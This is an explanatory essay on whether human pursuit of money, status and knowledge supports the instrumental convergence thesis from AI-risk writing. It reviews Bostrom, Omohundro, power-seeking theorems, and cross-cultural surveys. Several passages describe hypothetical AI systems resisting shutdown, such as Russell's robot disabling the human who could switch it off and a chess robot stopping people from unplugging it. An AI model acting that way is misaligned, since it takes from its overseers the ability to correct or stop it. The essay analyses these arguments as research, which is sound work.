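# Do People's Pursuit of Money, Power and Knowledge Support the Instrumental Convergence Thesis?

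## The thesis that different goals call for the same means

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same generic means, such as money, influence, information or allies. An agent is anything that acts to bring about its goals, whether a person or a machine. The thesis comes from the literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where writers use it to predict how machines might behave even when nobody knows their goals in detail. Human beings seem to fit the thesis, since they want very different things out of life and yet many of them pursue money, standing, knowledge and friends. Whether this is evidence for the thesis depends on why people pursue these things and on what exactly the thesis means.

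A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose a woman's final goal is to see her brother, who lives abroad. She wants a plane ticket to get there, which is an instrumental goal and almost useless for anything except this trip. To buy the ticket she wants money, which she would also have wanted if her aim had been to learn the violin, sue her landlord or fund a chapel. Money is therefore a generic means, useful for many different final goals.

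### From "basic drives" to Bostrom's thesis

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro was the first to state the idea in full. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to model and improve themselves, to protect their goals and themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

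Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, described a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also want space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors, much as a human player would.

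The argument depends on agents behaving consistently, and Omohundro offered a reason to expect that they will. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Rivals can exploit such a person, so economic competition and natural selection both push agents towards consistency. But these pressures correct only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that redesigns itself could look for all of its weaknesses in advance. If that is right, people should fit the pattern less neatly than the machines Omohundro had in mind.

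The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named the thesis, and most later authors start from his wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goals across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom or good character. The better an agent plans, the more likely it is to notice what would serve its goals, so the better the thesis should predict what it does.

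Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom expected that convergence would still let an observer predict the generic means such a machine would pursue, but not the particular steps it would take to get them.

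In 2012, Bostrom named five categories of convergent instrumental value: self-preservation, preserving one's current final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. Money falls under resources, and knowledge fits with cognitive enhancement, since Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. Allies and influence over others have no category of their own in his list, although power has since become the main subject of dispute.

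### What Bostrom wrote about people

Bostrom discusses humans in his paper mostly to qualify the thesis. He does not offer them as proof, and several of his human examples count against the simple version.

He observed that people usually seek far more resources than they need to meet their biological needs. They do this partly for comfort and convenience, but in his view a great deal of the excess has social motives, because people accumulate and display wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Less commonly, they want it for altruistic projects or for expensive aims that have nothing to do with other people. When people seek money to gain friends and influence, which are useful for many further goals, they use one generic means to get another.

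If people accumulate mainly because they live among rivals and admirers, an agent without a social world might stop at some modest level. Bostrom saw this difficulty but rejected the inference for a superintelligence, by which he meant an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. With advanced technology, such an agent could turn raw matter into almost anything it valued, and gathering more would keep getting easier. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, provided the checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. So his reasons for expecting a machine to accumulate without limit are largely different from his reasons for why people accumulate.

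On knowledge, Bostrom listed grounds on which a sensible person may decline to learn more:

- Much information bears on none of the person's goals.
- Other people's expertise is often available, and learning takes time and effort.
- People may value certain kinds of ignorance for their own sake.
- Sometimes a person gains more by making a credible commitment, or by satisfying other people's wishes about what he or she should know.

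A standard result in decision theory is that information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it. Bostrom pointed out that this assumes that knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself and that other agents cannot see into the decision-maker's mind. Either assumption can fail for human beings.

Two more of Bostrom's categories fit people awkwardly. Almost anyone with plans for next year has an instrumental reason to survive, but Bostrom noted that people usually also want to survive for its own sake, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether the instrumental reason influences them. An agent should also want to keep its present final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but people often let theirs change. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child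 for its own sake.

A similar qualification applies to technology, since a machine that raises output serves its owner's goals but can hinder someone else's. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

Bostrom objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull that willpower sometimes overcomes. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of those aims. Yet we would not normally say that a typical person has a drive to file taxes. So people with different goals can nearly all share a habit without having any appetite for it.

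### Three senses of "instrumental"

The tax return shows that people can share a means without desiring it. Conversely, people can strongly desire something that was a useful means mainly for their ancestors. The word "instrumental" covers both cases and a third, and the human evidence is hard to interpret without separating them.

A thing may be *useful in fact* to an agent's goals, whether or not the agent knows it. An agent may have *chosen* it, believing rightly or wrongly that it would be useful. Or a person may want it because of an *evolved drive*, a motive that natural selection favored because it helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not it serves the person's present goals.

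Suppose Marta moves to a new town to open a bakery and befriends her neighbour Paul because they find the same things funny. A year later Paul, who knows every landlord in the district, finds her cheaper premises. The friendship was useful in fact, but she did not choose it for that reason. If she had instead heard about Paul's contacts and befriended him to get the premises, the friendship would have been a chosen means, even if Paul turned out to know no landlords. Or she might have befriended him because she was lonely and wanted company. If people want company because ancestors with companions left more descendants, then that want is an evolved drive. Marta can have it without knowing anything about evolution, and it may persist when the friendship takes up hours that the bakery needs.

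An observer who sees Marta and Paul drinking coffee cannot tell these cases apart, and in real life the motives mix. A change of circumstances helps distinguish them. Once Marta has signed the lease, she still has a reason to ring Paul if she was lonely, but not if she only wanted premises.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the general form of this test. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere, not because they have a ticket-buying drive. Such a drive would make people buy tickets whether or not they had a journey to make. Similarly, a strong chess program usually protects its pawns, but it gives one up at once when doing so leads to checkmate, which shows that it does not value pawns for their own sake.

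On Arbital's account, natural selection gave people an appetite for knowledge that is separate from their other goals. A pure planner, by contrast, would estimate how useful each fact was to its goals and learn the useful ones. Human curiosity evolved because knowledge was useful to our ancestors, but that does not make usefulness the curious person's purpose, any more than it makes spreading the genes for curiosity their purpose.

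The argument for instrumental convergence is that certain things help with most goals, and that capable agents notice this and therefore choose them. An evolved drive can produce the same behaviour without the agent noticing that these things are useful, so a record of what people seek does not by itself show whether the argument is correct.

### Three claims inside the thesis

The thesis also bundles together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power and thereby cause a catastrophe, pulls them apart. Under plainer names than his own, they are:

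- **The usefulness claim** (his "Goal Realization"): generic means raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- **The pursuit claim** ("Goal Pursuit"): a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- **The extreme pursuit claim** ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"): they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

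Bostrom states the usefulness claim and treats the pursuit claim as its consequence. Thorstad denies that the second simply follows from the first. The usefulness claim is about individual goals, while the pursuit claim is about agents, who have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many things, but he would still not rob a bank to get it. He also shows that several recent authors define "instrumental convergence" as the usefulness claim alone, so two people can both accept the thesis and disagree about what agents will do.

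Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of usefulness would be that people with more money, information or allies get further with their various aims. How eagerly people pursue these things is only indirect evidence, since they may be wrong about what helps them. A means must also compare well with the alternatives, not just with having nothing. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. Buying it would get a traveller there, but so would a $400 ticket, which leaves more money for everything else. Similarly, a fair test of whether money is useful has to count the years people spend earning it.

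The usefulness claim also has a formal limit when applied to power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory to model the question and concludes that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction. This is because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. For example, a seat in parliament and a large fortune each give a person opportunities that the other does not.

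The evidence for the pursuit claim is people's behaviour, and it has to come from people whose final goals really differ. Such evidence is hard to get, because Bostrom thought all human minds form a small, tight cluster among possible minds. The claim is about what is likely, so a single hermit does not refute it, but large groups of people who could have gathered wealth or influence and consistently declined to would be a serious problem for it. People's reasons also matter. If they seek a means because they see that it serves their plans, their behaviour supports the step from usefulness to pursuit. It gives much less support if an evolved drive is responsible.

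The extreme pursuit claim depends on how far people will go and how much they will harm others. Thorstad points out that most people want to be paid, that far fewer seek great power by seriously harming others, and that very few seek control of the whole world. He adds that people hold back partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find world domination rather unappealing. That is plausible, but the fact that most people hold back is weak evidence for it. On Bostrom's account, agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources, or that face rivals of similar strength, may often find that gathering more isn't worthwhile, and nearly every human being who has ever lived was in that position. Tarsney likewise found convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Better evidence would come from people who could have taken such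 power with little sacrifice, and whose choice either way could be traced to what they wanted.

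## The argument from human behaviour, premise by premise

Since people with very different aims chase many of the same things, it is tempting to count humanity as a test that the instrumental convergence thesis has already passed. Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- **Pattern premise:** people in very different societies seek the same generic means, such as money, influence, knowledge and allies.
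- **Reason premise:** they do so because these means serve their varied final goals.
- **Generality premise:** what makes them do so is planning ability as such, not something peculiar to human beings.
- **Conclusion:** other intelligent agents with varied goals will probably pursue the same means.

Bostrom did not argue this way, but it is a natural argument to make, and each premise needs its own support.

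Sugar shows that the pattern premise can hold while the reason premise fails. People in nearly every society like sweet food, whatever their other goals, but hardly anyone eats it because it helps them achieve those goals. Identity papers show that the generality premise can fail even when the other two hold. Nearly every adult in a modern state has them, and for good reason, because it is hard to open a bank account or cross a border without them. But a planner living where there were no states would have no use for them.

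### Rival explanations of the pattern

Shared evolved drives could lead people to pursue the same means without anyone working out that those means are useful. Ancestors who stored food, learned about their surroundings and kept friends may have left more descendants, who inherited those appetites. Bostrom expected even an intelligent alien, if it had evolved, to have motives concerning food, injury, predators and offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about their reputation. He thought an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. If human pursuits come from such motives, they are evidence about evolved animals and not about planners in general.

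Shared institutions may also explain why people pursue money. Where food, housing and medicine are for sale, people need money whatever else they want. They may reason well from ends to means, but the market explains why their reasoning leads them all to money. This explanation threatens the generality premise more than the reason premise, and it matters less if the other agents will live under the same institutions. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would want money for the same reason a human player does, because shops and tutors accept it.

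Or perhaps people's final goals hardly vary. Bostrom, who thought human minds form a tight cluster, used the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as an example. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we compare them only with other humans. Among all possible minds they would be close neighbours, and an observer might not be able to tell their brains apart. If that is right, the behaviour of even billions of people is good evidence about what helps with human goals, but poor evidence about what helps with most possible goals.

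### Why the pattern is weak evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference a rival explanation makes. Suppose an observer is unsure whether people seek generic means because they plan or because they have evolved drives. After seeing some evidence E, the observer should revise the odds like this:

odds of planning after E = odds of planning before E × (probability of E if people plan ÷ probability of E if drives move them)

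The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the odds, however striking it looks.

These numbers are invented to show how Bayes' rule works. Suppose the probability that people in very different societies seek the same means is 0.9 if they plan, because planners would usually notice that money and allies help. Suppose it is 0.8 if drives move them, because natural selection would have favoured much the same things. The ratio is about 1.1, so an observer who began 50% confident that people plan would end up about 53% confident.

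The evidence is stronger when the two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the probability that people stop seeking something once it no longer helps them is 0.7 if they plan but only 0.2 if drives move them. Seeing them stop gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which should raise an observer's confidence in planning from 50% to about 78%. If they carry on instead, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.8, and that confidence should fall from 50% to about 27%.

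Evidence from more societies does little to decide between the two explanations. An observer who has found the pattern in ten societies would expect to find it in an eleventh on either explanation, since all humans would share any evolved drives. The pattern is strong evidence against the view that people's means vary as widely as their aims, but people who explain it by evolved drives do not hold that view.

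Most people presumably have drives and also make plans, so in practice the issue is how much of the behaviour each accounts for.

### Four tests that could separate planning from drives

A planner wants a means only to the extent that it improves the chance of reaching some goal, after allowing for the effort and resources needed to get it. The planner should therefore lose interest in the means once it no longer improves that chance.

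One test is whether people stop pursuing a means once it becomes useless to them. Someone who has spent years cultivating editors and then retires to grow apples has little instrumental reason to keep up with the ones she never liked. If she still does, habit or a drive is a likelier explanation than a plan. Money is the hardest thing to test this way because it is useful for so much that a person nearly always has some other goal it would serve.

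People who seek money, power or knowledge only as a means to their goals should stop when getting more is no longer worth what they give up for it. Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, might never stop if it gave up nothing to get extra resources. People give up time and effort, so someone with modest goals should stop at some point. But someone who wants to fund as many hospitals as possible might never have enough, so whether a person stops is a useful test only if the observer knows something about their goals.

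If people pursue a resource as a means to other ends, they should pursue it less when a substitute is available. Other people's expertise can substitute for one's own knowledge, and good insurance can replace some savings. A planner who buys insurance should therefore keep less money for emergencies, while someone with an appetite for hoarding would probably save about as much as before.

Another test is whether people stop pursuing these things when they have little time left. Most generic means bring their benefits later, so a planner with a month to live should lose interest in them unless some of her goals concern what happens after her death. A dying woman who keeps saving for her grandchildren's schooling, for example, may still be planning well.

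A drive can also pass these tests if natural selection has made it switch off when it is no longer useful. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. It needs its brain less once it has settled, but no one would say it planned this. Hunger fades after a meal for similar reasons. The tests are therefore most informative in circumstances our ancestors never met, such as having an insurance policy, because selection could not have prepared a response to them. In familiar circumstances, the invented 0.2 would have to be higher and the ratio would shrink.

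The four tests also bear only on the reason premise. Someone who seeks money purely because she lives in a market economy could pass them all, and so could a population of planners who all wanted the same thing. To test these rival explanations, an observer would need to study people who live under different institutions or have unusual final goals.

### Orangutans and the coffee robot

Researchers publicly debated the drive explanation in 2019. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and so reproduce. But they thought intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do".

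Zador and LeCun took their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conceded that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, but concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They added that the people who seek powerful positions are rarely the smartest, but cited no study for this.

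The elephant example is a fairly good argument against the idea that intelligence alone produces a desire for power, assuming males and females are about equally intelligent. But supporters of the thesis don't rely on that idea. They expect an agent to seek power when power would serve its goals, and male and female elephants would gain different things from dominance.

In the online discussion that followed, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate? One possible answer is that an animal that lives alone has few others to dominate and little to gain by it. An animal that sought dominance only as a means to other goals would not bother in that position either, so the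 orangutan example does little to show whether the drive to dominate is instrumental or built in.

LeCun also wrote that laws give people instrumental goals such as not stealing, because they want to avoid punishment, and that the desire for social acceptance has a similar effect. If so, instrumental goals are strong enough to govern a good deal of human conduct, at least where institutions reward them, which fits poorly with his own claim.

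Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, replied that no drive is necessary. He described a robot in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. If there is, for example, a 2% chance that the human will act, the robot delivers the coffee 98% of the time if it leaves the button alone, and always if it presses it. The best policy is to press the button however small the risk, even though the robot does not fear or hate anyone and nobody has given it a survival instinct.

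Zador questioned whether switching off the human would really be the best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brought a 5% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, it would do better to accept the risk of the human switching it off. He added that an all-powerful robot would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only described what was optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador's is a good objection to the pursuit claim, since real attempts to gain control are risky and use a lot of resources. It does not refute Russell's point that a robot with an ordinary goal can have a reason to protect itself.

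LeCun also replied that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and then anyone could turn it off. This applies the uselessness test to a machine. Russell's robot ought to pass, because it wanted to survive only in order to deliver the coffee. A robot whose job was to keep supplying coffee would never finish, so it would not lose its interest in survival.

Russell's argument contains no premise about people, so if it works, it would work equally well in a world where humans had never cared about money or rank. Even if LeCun and Zador are right that human dominance is an evolved drive, which would make the reason premise false for dominance, the robot would still press the button. His reply therefore makes the human evidence unnecessary to the thesis, but it does not show that the evidence supports it.

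### What natural selection adds

Even if drives explain why people pursue money, power and knowledge, a version of the generality premise might still hold, because any process of selection might give capable agents the same drives. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will tend to make them selfish and dominant. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute this inference in *The Selfish Machine?*.

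Hendrycks relied on a minimal definition of natural selection, on which it occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets all three conditions. Breeders have nevertheless produced many meek, obedient dogs, partly because people kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. They have also bred fighting dogs to be vicious. What selection produces therefore depends on who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection, with no one choosing, favours self-preservation and gathering resources in nearly all circumstances, and that AI systems reproducing outside human control could be very dangerous.

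This weakens any inference from human drives to the drives of agents with a different history. It gives a little support to the usefulness claim, because animals with very different ways of life have all done better by surviving and securing resources. But these were useful for a single end, reproduction, in many situations, whereas the thesis concerns many final goals. Boudry and Friederich expressly exclude instrumental convergence from their paper, so they do not challenge Russell's argument.

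### Showing usefulness without looking at people

Other authors have tried to establish the usefulness claim by mathematics alone. Russell's model had one goal, but the thesis is about a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of model to work out what would be best for most goals.

They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. Suppose every place an agent might end up gets a random score between 0 and 1 for how much the agent wants to be there. An agent that can reach only one place expects a score of 1/2. An agent that can reach two picks the better one, which scores 2/3 on average. With three places the average is 3/4. Having more options raises the expected score even though nobody has specified what the agent wants.

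Turner and colleagues then proved that when one path offers a copy of everything on another path, plus more, the larger path is the best choice for most goals. Many models in which an agent can be destroyed or shut down have this form, because an agent that is off has only one future. On their account, the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, so the argument doesn't assume that machines resemble us. The model also fits the test about having little future left. If an agent cares only about its next step, and the scores are random in the same way everywhere, it is no more likely to prefer the larger path than the smaller one.

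But more power is not always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of the possible goals. The same numbers arise in a simple case with three towns, each equally likely to be the one a traveller wants. A main road goes to all three, and a side road goes more directly to two of them. The main road keeps more options open, but the side road is the better choice two times out of three.

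The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in a draft paper titled *Instrumental Convergence?* He imagined an agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices those desires would favour. A choice counted as favoured if the agent was more likely to make it than some of the alternatives, even if it would probably choose something else. He found only three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. For instance, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

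Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that everything useful to have is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. He thinks even having more options could be a burden, since choosing takes longer and other people may resent it.

Tarsney found more support for the thesis by asking what range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. If one position allows everything that another does and extends that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first position. Money might come close to meeting this condition, as might free information, which never takes an option away. But Tarsney admits that applying these results to resources involves a good deal of idealization, and that nearly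 all real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

The disagreement over resources probably has a lot to do with what an agent gives up to get them. Tarsney's strongest results concern positions that are better in every respect, whereas Gallow allows the agent to care about these sacrifices. People do care about them. For example, a job with long hours brings in money but takes away evenings at home.

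When neither position includes everything the other offers, even a perfect planner's choice depends on its goals. Tarsney's proof of this can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, then picks at random from the other three. The other lets it give one outcome a 1/2 chance and leaves each of the rest with a 1/6 chance. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first, which guarantees avoiding it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals could not predict which it would choose.

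None of these results establishes the pursuit claim for real agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that some of the theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, not the pursuit of power. He also finds the models too simple. They use tools from basic reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but researchers generally agree that these tools capture only part of human thinking.

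Human evidence could therefore still matter, because people are capable planners who pursue several goals at once and must give something up for each. They would be a poor guide to an agent that could easily take control of everything. But Tarsney thinks that where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power, and seeking more may mean giving up a quiet private life, the general usefulness of power may be relatively weak evidence of what agents will do.

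## What people across cultures say they want

Psychologists have asked tens of thousands of people around the world about their principles, motives and ideal lives. The answers support the pattern premise better for some means than for others. People in most countries care about being respected, but they rate power and wealth low as principles to live by, and most can name a sum of money that would be enough.

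### Power as a guiding principle

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared what people in 63 nations treat as guiding principles in their lives. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values, such as "honest" or "wealth", from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of these values into ten broad types and averaged the ratings within each. They also adjusted the scores so that every sample averaged about 4, because people in different nations use rating scales differently.

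They had three sets of samples. One consisted of adults in 13 nations, and these samples represented the local or national population at least roughly. The others were about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. The adults' average ratings were:

| Type of value | Some of the items | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 |
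| Self-direction | freedom, curious, choosing own goals | 4.42 |
| Universalism | social justice, equality, wisdom | 4.42 |
| Security | family security, social order | 4.38 |
| Conformity | politeness, obedient | 4.19 |
| Achievement | successful, capable, influential | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | daring, an exciting life | 3.08 |
| Tradition | humble, devout | 2.85 |
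| Power | social power, authority, wealth, preserving my public image | 2.35 |

Teachers and students also put benevolence first, self-direction and universalism next, and power last, with average scores of 2.38 and 2.39. In 83% of all samples, the ratings of the ten types correlated at .80 or higher with the average across nations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The four power items cover money, standing and command over other people, which are much of what supporters of the thesis would expect everyone to seek. Other means that are useful for many goals appear higher in the table. "Influential" is an achievement item, and two items related to knowledge, "curious" and "wisdom", belong to types near the top.

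The low rank of power does not contradict the instrumental convergence thesis, because Schwartz and Bardi asked about guiding principles, which are closer to final goals than to means. A father who rates "helpful" at 7 and "wealth" at 1 may still work six days a week to pay his daughter's school fees. Someone who wants money purely as a means should rate it low as a guiding principle, but so should someone who doesn't much want money, so the ratings do little to help us tell the two apart.

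Schwartz and Bardi's own tentative explanation is that groups depend on cooperation, and people who pursue power often harm or exploit others, so parents and leaders have reason to discourage the pursuit of power. Societies still have to grant power some legitimacy to motivate effort and justify their hierarchies. Schwartz and Bardi also mention self-determination theory, a psychological account of basic needs, which holds that close relationships and autonomy are directly satisfying but pursuing money, fame or power is not. If they are right about cooperation, most people have a strong competing reason not to gather too much power. This would be a human example of Thorstad's point that agents with several goals will not always sacrifice their other goals for a useful means.

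The agreement between nations is also what we would expect if, as Bostrom suggests, human minds form a tight cluster, and it makes people a poorer test of a thesis about widely varying goals. However, the correlations compare national averages, so two neighbours may differ far more than two countries do. The Black African samples also departed from the common pattern, with the average respondent ranking conformity first and giving unusually little weight to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi attribute this to growing up in large, hierarchical households.

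### Family first, with status in the middle

A second group of researchers studies "fundamental social motives", which probably evolved because our ancestors kept facing the same problems, such as avoiding disease, finding a partner and caring for children. In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020) had 3,214 adults rank ten goals, including having others respect their status, by importance in their current lives. Caring for family and staying with a partner most often came first, and finding a new partner most often came last.

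These adults were interested in life coaching and had an average age of 47, so Ko and colleagues also looked at ratings from 7,296 people in 27 countries. People again rated family motives high and finding a partner low. Even the groups that cared most about finding a partner, such as students and single people, rated caring for family as more important. Ko and colleagues later corrected coding errors in the Spanish data, but the corrections did not substantially change their conclusions.

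Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) published a larger set of ratings, from 15,915 people, in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. Its first wave includes all 27 countries from the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into scores for 11 motives. The status statements included "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position".

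Status averaged 4.60 in the first wave, fifth of the 11 motives. In the second wave, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it averaged 4.56 and came seventh, behind avoiding disease and protecting oneself from dangerous people. Caring for relatives, caring for children and keeping a partner averaged between about 5.4 and 5.8. National averages for status ranged from 3.70 in the second American sample to 5.81 in the first Senegalese one. People in every country rated caring for their relatives above status in both waves.

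The gap between family and status may partly reflect wording, since people more readily agree that providing for their children is important than admit to guarding their rank. Still, status scored around or above the midpoint of the scale in nearly every country, which supports the pattern premise for respect. Putting family first is also consistent with the thesis, because raising children takes money, knowledge and other people's help. Pick and colleagues did not measure the desire for money, so their data can't show whether devoted parents seek more money.

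### Wanting respect for its own sake

Status is also the means that psychologists have most directly argued people want as an end. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from several fields and concluded that the desire is fundamental. By status they mean the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone because they think he or she can help them. They distinguish it from power, which comes from controlling resources or punishments. An unpopular manager who got the job through a relative has power over his staff but little status among them.

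Anderson and colleagues counted a motive as fundamental only if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives a wide range of behaviour, it does not derive from another motive, and it appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They found support for all four criteria. For example, a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that people who felt respected were happier in every region. Anderson and colleagues also found that people watch closely for changes in their standing, prefer groups that give them more of it, and react strongly to threats to it.

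Differences in what the studies measure help to explain why "power" came last for Schwartz and Bardi while status does fairly well elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues complain that many studies combine status with money, power and good looks, so an effect of status alone may disappear in the average. Schwartz and Bardi's power score also mixes public image with wealth and authority. People may care a lot about their colleagues' respect and very little about having power over others.

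The third requirement matters most for the reason premise, because if people want respect as an end in itself, their pursuit of it does not show that they see it as useful for other goals. But Anderson and colleagues mainly set out to rule out the possibility that people want respect because they want to belong. They showed that respect predicts happiness even among people who feel equally accepted and liked. This leaves open whether respected people are happier because of what respect brings them, and the review lists influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources among the rewards of respect.

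In one experiment in the review, participants imagined meeting someone whom others respected either a great deal or very little, which made them feel lower or higher in status by comparison. Those who felt higher reported greater well-being afterwards, although nothing else in their lives had changed. This suggests that people enjoy being respected apart from any rewards it brings, at least for a moment. An evolved drive would explain this well, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that status helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But they add that even someone who rejects the evolutionary story should expect people to pursue status, because it is so useful in the societies we live in now.

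The desire for respect may also have no natural stopping point, because how much people want can depend on how much others have. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Striving for superiority*, the 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If that is typical, a group could not satisfy its members simply by respecting them all more.

### How much money would be enough

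Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. According to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the researchers' own account on the website of CUSP, a British research centre, participants were asked to ignore the practical difficulty of getting the money. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the person the richest in the world at the time.

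Most people in every country named a limited sum, while between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some, most chose $1 million or less.

These answers are evidence against the idea that people pursue money without limit. Bostrom thought that difficulty and rivalry often hold people back, but neither applied here because the money was free, and most people still did not ask for all of it. An agent with any goal that an extra billion dollars could advance should have taken it, unless having it would be a burden. The result fits Thorstad's suggestion that most people avoid extremes partly because extremes do not appeal to them, and it makes human beings poor evidence for the extreme pursuit claim.

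The claim that people pursue money still holds, since even $1 million is more than most people will ever have. Someone whose ideal life costs that much has a reason to seek money for as long as she lives. The question was also about each person's own ideal life, so a woman who would gladly spend $100 billion on hospitals might leave them out of her answer.

A substantial minority of people had unlimited wants. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence more than others did. They may have wanted endless money because they prized power for its own sake, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. Unlimited wants were no more common in rich countries than in poor ones. They were generally more common where people put the group first and accept differences in power. China was an exception, according to Bath Spa University's *Who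 wants to be a billionaire?*, because few people there had unlimited wants.

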